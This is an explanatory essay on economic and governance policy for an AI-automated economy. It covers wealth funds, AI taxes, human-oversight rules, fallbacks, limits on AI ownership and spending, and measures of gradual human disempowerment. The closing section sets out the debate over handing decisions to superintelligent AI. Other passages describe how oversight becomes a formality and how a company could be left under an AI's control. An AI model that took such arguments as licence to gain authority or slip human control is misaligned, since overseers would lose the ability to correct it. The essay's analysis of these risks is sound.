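A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of a whole population and pays out part of the returns. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the most ambitious American version, a bill from June 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to the fund. The office values that stake at $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of it each year would give each American slightly more than $1,000 annually.

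The bill covers any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), and a company with other businesses would have to split them off. Half of any shares a covered company issued later would also go to the fund, so to give its staff 100 new shares, it would have to create 200.

At the same 5%, a fund would need about $65 trillion to pay every adult $12,000 a year, more than nine times what Sanders proposes. Fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their earnings, so unless they began to pay large dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in a decade. If share prices fell, the public would also bear losses through smaller payments, although Sanders's office says the losses would fall on the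 companies and not the federal government.

Unlike most of the other proposals, the bill would also give the public a say in what the companies do. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The government may tax property but may not take it without compensation, so courts would have to decide whether a demand for half a company's stock is a tax or a taking. The question may not arise soon, because Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

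In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In an article defending his bill, Sanders cited both OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the general idea (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). Anthropic's support was weaker than that suggests, because its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed wealth funds among nine kinds of policy that deserved study and added that the list did not necessarily represent the company's positions.

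President Trump prefers voluntary government stakes in AI companies. He ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, and *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a gift of OpenAI shares. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. Small stakes would not replace anyone's wages. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. A 5% annual return on that stake would pay each American about $9 a year.

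Axios also points out that a government with such a stake would gain financially whenever the company grew. It might then hesitate to regulate the company, or to let a competitor take its customers. A large public fund would give voters the same mixed motives, since a safety rule that lowered share prices would also lower their dividends.

A fund can survive while its payments shrink, as happened in Alaska. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but does not mention the dividend. In 2016, after falling oil prices caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising much larger dividends, but the legislature has mostly refused to fund them, and the 2025 dividend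 was $1,000. Voters with jobs could not protect this popular payment, so people who have no other income may not be able to protect theirs.

### Shares in people's own names

A government can also give shares to individuals instead of holding them for everyone. The United States has begun to do this on a small scale with "Trump Accounts", putting $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes opening such accounts to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. The government or AI companies could fund the accounts partly with AI shares. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Trump administration officials have discussed something similar.

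Anthropic calls this "pre-distribution", because people would own assets before AI took their jobs. It wants the accounts to start now, while unemployment is low, since they need time to grow. An account earning 5% a year has to hold $240,000 to pay out $12,000 a year. A deposit of $1,000 would take 58 years to reach that sum at 10% a year, or 21 years at the 30% that Trammell and Patel consider possible under full automation. Anthropic accepts that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

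The case for adding AI shares to Trump Accounts has also weakened. The accounts can hold only index funds, but AI-related technology companies already make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Anthropic is now a listed company. The amount of money in the accounts matters much more than which shares they hold.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, wants more people to own shares. He wants to do this through new kinds of retirement investment and through tokenisation, which means recording assets digitally so that people can buy small pieces of them. People with nothing to invest could not buy even small pieces, so somebody would have to give them the shares. BlackRock would earn fees from managing those shares.

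Owners can also lose shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many citizens were poor and sold their vouchers for cash, others put them into funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen came to own much of Russian industry. A government could forbid people to sell, as Davidson suggests. Anthropic would instead let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house. This would help them between jobs, but the first workers to lose their jobs could end up with the least money in their accounts.

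### Allotments of compute

In a 2024 interview, Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a much more limited "Right to AI", meaning affordable access and training. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat compute as a public resource, much like land, and distribute the income from it.

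Such an allotment would have to be a percentage of all compute rather than a fixed amount. As total compute grew, a fixed allotment would become a shrinking share of it, and its owners would fall behind the economy just as workers do in Restrepo's model.

Unlike land, chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. Unless people kept the chips at home, they would depend on the company that ran the data centre, which could change its terms or cut them off, as AI suppliers can do to business customers today.

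### When economists favour taxing machines

Most of these proposals need tax revenue, and most proposals for new taxes would tax capital. Economists have traditionally advised against this, because the tax takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. Suppose an investment earns 5% a year and the government takes 30% of the return. After 10 years the saver has 13% less than she would have had without the tax, and after 40 years she has 44% less. People respond by saving less, firms buy fewer machines, and workers who would have used those machines earn less. In the 1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed separately that, under certain assumptions, the best tax rate on capital in the long run is zero.

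A tax on robots alone looks even worse by this reasoning. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government with a full set of taxes on what people earn and buy should not also tax the goods that firms use in production. It should instead let firms produce as much as possible and then redistribute the result.

Real tax systems are far from those assumptions, and many already favour machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour at 25% to 34%, and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a person can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $115. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on the machine, the person costs the firm $130 and the machine about $121, so the firm automates even though the machine uses more resources. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents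 and Robots* (2026) calls this "inefficient automation". A government could correct it by cutting payroll taxes, without a robot tax.

Another reason to tax automation is that people cannot easily change occupations. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) concludes that a government should tax robots while workers too old to retrain are still in the labour force, and stop when they retire. The best rate may be low. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, 2023) estimates it at between 1% and 3.7%.

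*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive work start to consider manual jobs. Governments raise much of their revenue from well-paid cognitive workers. If AI pushes their pay down towards that of manual workers, heavy taxes will lead some of them to switch. A tax on AI keeps pay for cognitive work higher, so fewer people leave it and the government can redistribute more.

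Taxes would change most if wages nearly disappeared, because governments would then find it hard to avoid taxing capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) consider which taxes would suit each stage of AI's development. They start with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and suppliers charge for. As long as people do most of the consuming, taxing the tokens sold to them works like a sales tax and does not discourage firms from investing. If AI systems later used most of the economy's resources to build more AI, a tax on people's spending would miss nearly all economic activity. Governments might then have to tax compute, even though this would slow growth. The foundations that Kulveit imagines, which reinvest all their income, would pay almost nothing under a consumption tax.

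These taxes are mostly still proposals. Sanders's staff on a Senate committee recommended a robot tax in October 2025. The closest policy to take effect is a South Korean reform that made a tax credit for investment in automation less generous from 2018. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that taxes on tokens or compute deserve serious study, although they would reduce its own profits. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's 2026 framework reserves these taxes for its worst scenario, along with higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, basic income and wealth funds, and does not choose among these options.

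That scenario begins when unemployment rises well above 10%, and the rate was 4% in November. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and the labour share of income.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an objection from earlier work on robots that the taxed object is hard to define, since a self-checkout till and a spreadsheet both replace labour. Tokens are easier to count, but a fixed tax of $1 per million would double the price of a cheap model that costs $1 per million and add only 4% to the price of an advanced one that costs $25, though the advanced model probably replaces more workers. A percentage tax on the price would avoid this problem but raise little at first. At 10%, it would bring in about $37 per American adult for every $100 billion of AI sales.

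### How a tax on AI could move abroad

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that taxing AI use would let foreign suppliers undercut American ones if the tax does not reach them. If a 20% tax raised the price of an American supplier's AI work from $10 to $12, a foreign supplier with an equally good model could charge $11 and win the customer. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* presents this objection alongside the more cautious view of the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, which would tax capital or consumption broadly without singling out AI.

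A government can meet much of the objection by taxing the buyer, as value-added tax (VAT) already does. A household in France pays French VAT on a digital service whether the seller is in Paris or San Francisco, so the seller gains nothing by moving. The United States is the only G7 country without a national VAT. If it could tax every dollar of consumer spending, a rate of about 14.5% would pay for the $12,000 basic income. Real VATs exempt so much that they cover little more than half of spending, so the actual rate would be nearer 25%. People living on the basic income would also pay part of it back in VAT.

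Buyers can avoid a tax on AI services by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, since no sale takes place. The government could instead tax the chips that run the models, but a company can put its chips in another country and receive the results over the internet.

Companies can move profits even more easily than data centres, by assigning their patents and software to a subsidiary in a country with low taxes. Suppose a company makes $100 of profit worldwide and 60% of its sales in the United States, but reports only $20 of profit there. The tax specialist David Gamage, whose proposals Anthropic published in 2025, would treat the company and its subsidiaries as one business and divide the profit among countries according to where the customers are, so the United States could tax $60.

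Investors can leave a country that taxes capital more heavily than its neighbours, so many such taxes would probably need international cooperation, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Such cooperation has been hard to maintain. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules after the US government objected.

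The United States has an advantage in taxing the owners of AI companies, since many of the largest owners are Americans and it taxes its citizens wherever they live. A country that buys its AI from abroad cannot tax the supplier's owners or most of the supplier's profits, so it would have to tax its own consumers to support the unemployed.

### Whether payments would create a new dependence

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, which "would now have gained economic leverage over humans". A worker depends on her employer, but the employer also needs her, and she can look for another job. Someone who lives on a state payment can't turn to another payer, and the state needs nothing from her in return.

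A government could use that leverage without abolishing the payments, by delaying them to a rebellious region, adding conditions, or letting inflation reduce their value. In late 2010 Iran began paying nearly all its citizens a monthly sum that at first equalled about 29% of the median household's income. The government then left the amount unchanged for more than a decade of high inflation, until it was worth very little.

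Writing a basic income into a constitution would make it harder to cut, though American cases suggest that the exact wording matters a great deal. The Illinois constitution forbids the state from reducing its employees' pensions. When the legislature cut them anyway because of a pension debt of about $100 billion, the state's Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in 2015. Social Security has no such protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop paying benefits to an old man it had deported for past membership of the Communist Party, and ruled that paying in for years does not give anyone a fixed right to benefits. Adding a basic income guarantee to the US Constitution would require the approval of three quarters of the states, and the guarantee would need an inflation clause to keep the payment from losing value, as it did in Iran.

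Giving people shares in their own accounts answers part of the objection, because a government would have to take them back openly. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* adds that such accounts give the typical voter a stake in AI's success, which voters would presumably resist losing. But governments have taken people's accounts before. In 2008 Argentina moved nearly $30 billion from private pension accounts into the state system and promised the holders state pensions in return. It did this while elections and courts were working and most people still had jobs.

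Another reply is to keep a fund out of politicians' control. Sanders calls his commission independent, but the president would nominate its members, and in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent. Presidents would have less control over a private trust. AI companies could finance one through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. The trust's beneficiaries would depend on trustees they had not elected and could not remove.

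Having several sources of income would protect people more than perfecting any one source. Someone who receives a third of their income from the state, a third from their own shares and a third from a trust can survive the loss of one, much as a worker with savings can survive losing a job. The protection would be weaker if all three depended on the same AI companies' profits or on the same courts. Illinois's pensioners kept their money because the state obeyed a court ruling against it, when it still needed teachers, police officers and taxpayers.

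## Proposals to keep people in charge of economic decisions

A household with a secure income from several sources may still have no say in what AI systems do. Other proposals address control directly, and most target one stage in how decisions pass to AI and become hard to take back.

### Rules that require human oversight

Oversight rules are meant to keep human approval of AI decisions from becoming a formality. The best known is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who receives public benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's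 answer. Two competent people must each confirm a match from remote face recognition before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border officials.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The law firm Cooley notes that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

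A company can appoint someone to oversee an AI without changing any of its decisions. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, one reviewer working eight hours has less than three seconds for each. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 100 people. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and requires only that oversight measures be proportionate to the risk. Making reviewers aware of automation bias doesn't solve the problem either. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The second reviewer required for face-recognition matches may therefore add less protection than intended.

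In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He added that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who nominally checks it. Regulators could make oversight more meaningful by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of deliberately planted errors.

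Even effective oversight under Article 14 would not affect most business decisions, because the article protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could let AI choose its investments and suppliers without coming under these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims, so it might not cover the invented insurer's system.

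### Keeping people who can take over

If an overseer rejects an AI's decision, someone else has to make it. Tested fallbacks are meant to keep an organisation able to make such decisions without the AI.

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. In 2019, an attack locked the computers of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Some plants ran by hand, in some cases with help from retired workers who might not have been available a decade later. Other production lines stopped, and the attack cost the company roughly £45 million.

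A fallback rule could require a company to keep enough skilled staff, hold regular drills without AI, and restore a basic service by hand within a set time. Britain already has part of this in its financial regulation, which since March 2025 has required banks and insurers to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set in advance. But they may meet the limit by switching to another AI supplier, which resolves an outage but leaves them just as dependent on AI.

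Suppose a regulator required the insurer to process the most urgent tenth of its claims by hand within two weeks of losing its AI. In year five that would be 600 claims a month. Its two out-of-practice supervisors could handle only 200, but the team of five who practised every day could handle 1,000. The three extra salaries cost $216,000 a year, about 12% of what the AI saves. The insurer would not pay this voluntarily, but if every insurer had to, none would lose business to a cheaper rival, as with the rules for airline pilots.

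Drills only help with work that people are able to do themselves. No team could check millions of card payments for fraud as they happen, for example. For such services, the realistic fallback is an older, simpler program that staff understand, or a plan for doing without the service.

### Limits on what AI may own, sign or spend

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets. These restrictions would address a later stage, when AI systems start to control money that no person can redirect, as in the philanthropist's foundation.

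No country lets an AI system own property in its own name, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. But a ban on ownership may be easy to evade. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that someone could set up a company, write into its rules that it must do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company, but human trustees who promised to follow the AI's decisions would produce much the same result. A more useful law would require every company and foundation to have people who can overrule its AI and change where the money goes.

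The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, already allows computer programs, including AI systems, to make binding contracts with each other even if no person reviews the terms. Legislators could require a human signature on contracts above a certain value.

A spending limit for an AI agent has to cover total spending as well as each purchase. An agent that may spend up to $10,000 on any one purchase can still spend $4.5 million in a day by making 500 purchases of $9,000 each. American stockbrokers have had to follow a rule requiring limits on the total since 2011. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators found that Knight had no adequate automatic limit on its total exposure.

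Making companies liable for harm done by the AI they deploy gives them a reason to keep checking its decisions. In the earlier example, each check cost about $3.33. If a wrongly refused claim costs the insurer only $100, checking is worthwhile until the AI is right about 97% of the time. If the insurer must also cover the customer's loss, bringing the total to $2,000, checking is worthwhile until the AI is right about 99.8% of the time.

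Courts have so far held companies responsible for their AI. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The EU's new product liability law covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose insurer wrongly refused a claim. Liability also does not address the loss of influence itself, because people cannot sue over a harmless decision just because they no longer control it.

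### Steering research towards tools for workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson would intervene before companies choose what to automate. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they argue that developers can choose to build tools that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. One example is software that would help nurses treat patients who now have to see a doctor. Such software would create new tasks for people, which support labour's share of income in the task model. They propose public funding for research on these tools, equal tax rates on labour and machines, and a government centre of AI expertise that would advise on what schools and hospitals should buy.

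Critics object that nobody can tell in advance which tools will help workers and which will replace them. Cash machines took over the bank teller's main task, yet the number of American tellers kept growing for decades because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. A tool can also help workers first and replace them later. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the agents' productivity by 15% on average, and by about 30% for the least experienced. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, and a company could use the same records to train a chatbot to replace the agents.

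*Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes the related objection that the same automation can hurt some workers and help others. Satellite navigation, for example, automated the skill of experienced taxi drivers but let many other people earn money by driving.

These objections are strong against a policy that has to classify every new tool correctly, but they matter less for equal tax rates, which require no classification, or for research funding, where some failures are acceptable. A government could also judge tools by their results and keep buying those that raised pay or hiring. The approach would become less useful as AI came closer to being able to do every task, since a tool that needed a nurse this year might not need one next year.

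### Bargaining over AI

Workers can also negotiate over how their employer uses AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or reducing their credit because a script contains AI-written material. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their contract, which runs until 2030, prohibits equipment that works without a human operator. In Germany, employees elect works councils, which have a legal say over technology that monitors staff and can bring in an outside expert when an employer introduces AI.

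Workers often know which decisions need a person, and they can insist on keeping one while the company still has people with the skill to make them. But the dockworkers won because trade stopped without them. Workers' bargaining power depends on employers needing them, so it would be weakest when they most wanted to use it. Another limit is that unions represent people who already have jobs. The evidence so far suggests that AI reduces hiring before it causes dismissals, so a union could protect all its members while the number of jobs for newcomers shrank.

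### Slowing deployment

Slower deployment would give people time to retrain and companies time to build fallbacks, and in Korinek and Suh's scenarios it could also keep wages higher. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in AI development, but President Trump, the Chinese authorities and Nvidia's chief executive dismissed their fears (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

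That debate was mainly about how fast companies should build more powerful models. Governments could also let development continue but limit how quickly businesses adopt AI.

A country that held back automation could fall far behind others economically. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If one country's economy grew that fast while another country held back automation and grew by 3% a year, the first economy would almost double in size relative to the second within five years. Holding back automation would also delay new medicines and other benefits.

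Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this objection. They argue that the more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and that if only some countries restrict AI, the world's most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as "stopgaps" and think success would depend on international coordination. Their co-author Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians would keep promising human oversight but competition would prevent them from delivering it.

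The argument from competition is weaker for services that face little foreign competition. A country that kept human judges, or introduced AI slowly in its benefits offices, would pay more for those services but would hardly fall behind in trade. Losing human judgement in these services could also do a lot of damage.

### Measuring who decides

All these policies would work better if governments could tell how much influence people had already lost. Among the indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggest, AI's share of GDP seems the easiest to collect, because statisticians could begin with sales of AI services. But it could badly understate AI's role. If competition keeps AI cheap, AI could do most of an economy's work and still account for a small share of GDP. The hypothetical insurer, for example, pays $20,000 a month for a system that does work it used to pay $108,000 in wages for.

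Measuring the share of major decisions that AI makes would require surveys, and financial regulators have already run some. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. A government could now put similar questions to large companies in every industry. Firms would probably count a decision as human even if someone approved it in three seconds, so the survey should also ask how long reviewers spend on each decision and how many errors planted to test them they catch.

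Unsupervised AI spending is harder to define, since even a simple program that reorders printer paper spends money without supervision. Card companies could supply a partial figure, because in 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced credentials that identify purchases by AI agents. Transfers between companies would be much harder to track.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much widely read or watched material is created by people rather than AI, and how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. Researchers could already measure the length of laws and count their cross-references. Determining who wrote an article is becoming difficult because AI text is hard to recognise.

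Duvenaud told Wiblin about an effort to combine such measures into a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Any such index needs weights, and nobody knows the right ones. If people lost 40 points of influence over the economy and none over culture or the state, an index with equal weights would fall by only 13 points, although the economic loss might soon spread to the other two. Publishing the indicators separately would avoid this problem and show which kind of influence was shrinking.

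### Whether to hand over decisions at all

The remedies above assume that people should stay in charge, an assumption that the leaders of several AI companies argued about in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

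*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and the article reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

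Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption, and that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

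Amodei, Altman and Wang disagree less than the headlines suggest. All three oppose letting AI govern, and all three run businesses that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is useful but incomplete, because enough completed tasks can add up to governing. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but if AI decides every claim and no official could take over, it has become a large part of the government. None of the three specifies in his statements which decisions people should keep.

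Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI but do not want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who did not want to live under a benevolent AI but saw no other option, and feared extinction more than that.

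There is also a serious argument that handing decisions to AI could be right. If an AI system is more competent than people and acts in their interest, keeping a decision in human hands means accepting avoidable mistakes, some of them fatal. Researchers at Waymo found that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If there were a similar gap in medical or economic decisions, insisting on human control would cause many deaths. Democracies already give some decisions to experts whom voters do not choose. The Bank of England, for example, has set British interest rates since 1997 because politicians were tempted to cut them before elections.

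Parliament can take that power back, however, and can see whether the Bank is meeting its inflation target. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Duvenaud adds the practical argument that people who keep control can still choose to give it up later, but cannot choose to regain it once they have lost it.

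Being able to take decisions back can make it reasonable to hand them to an AI with less certainty about its motives. Suppose, using invented figures, that permanently handing over a decision gains 100 compared with keeping it if the AI is well-motivated, and loses 1,000 if it is not. The handover is then worthwhile only if people are at least 91% sure that the AI is well-motivated. Keeping a working fallback might reduce the gain to 90 but limit the loss to 50. A handover would then be worthwhile if people were at least 36% sure, and making it permanent would be better only if they were about 99% sure. The fallback limits the loss only if people notice that something is wrong and still know how to do the work.
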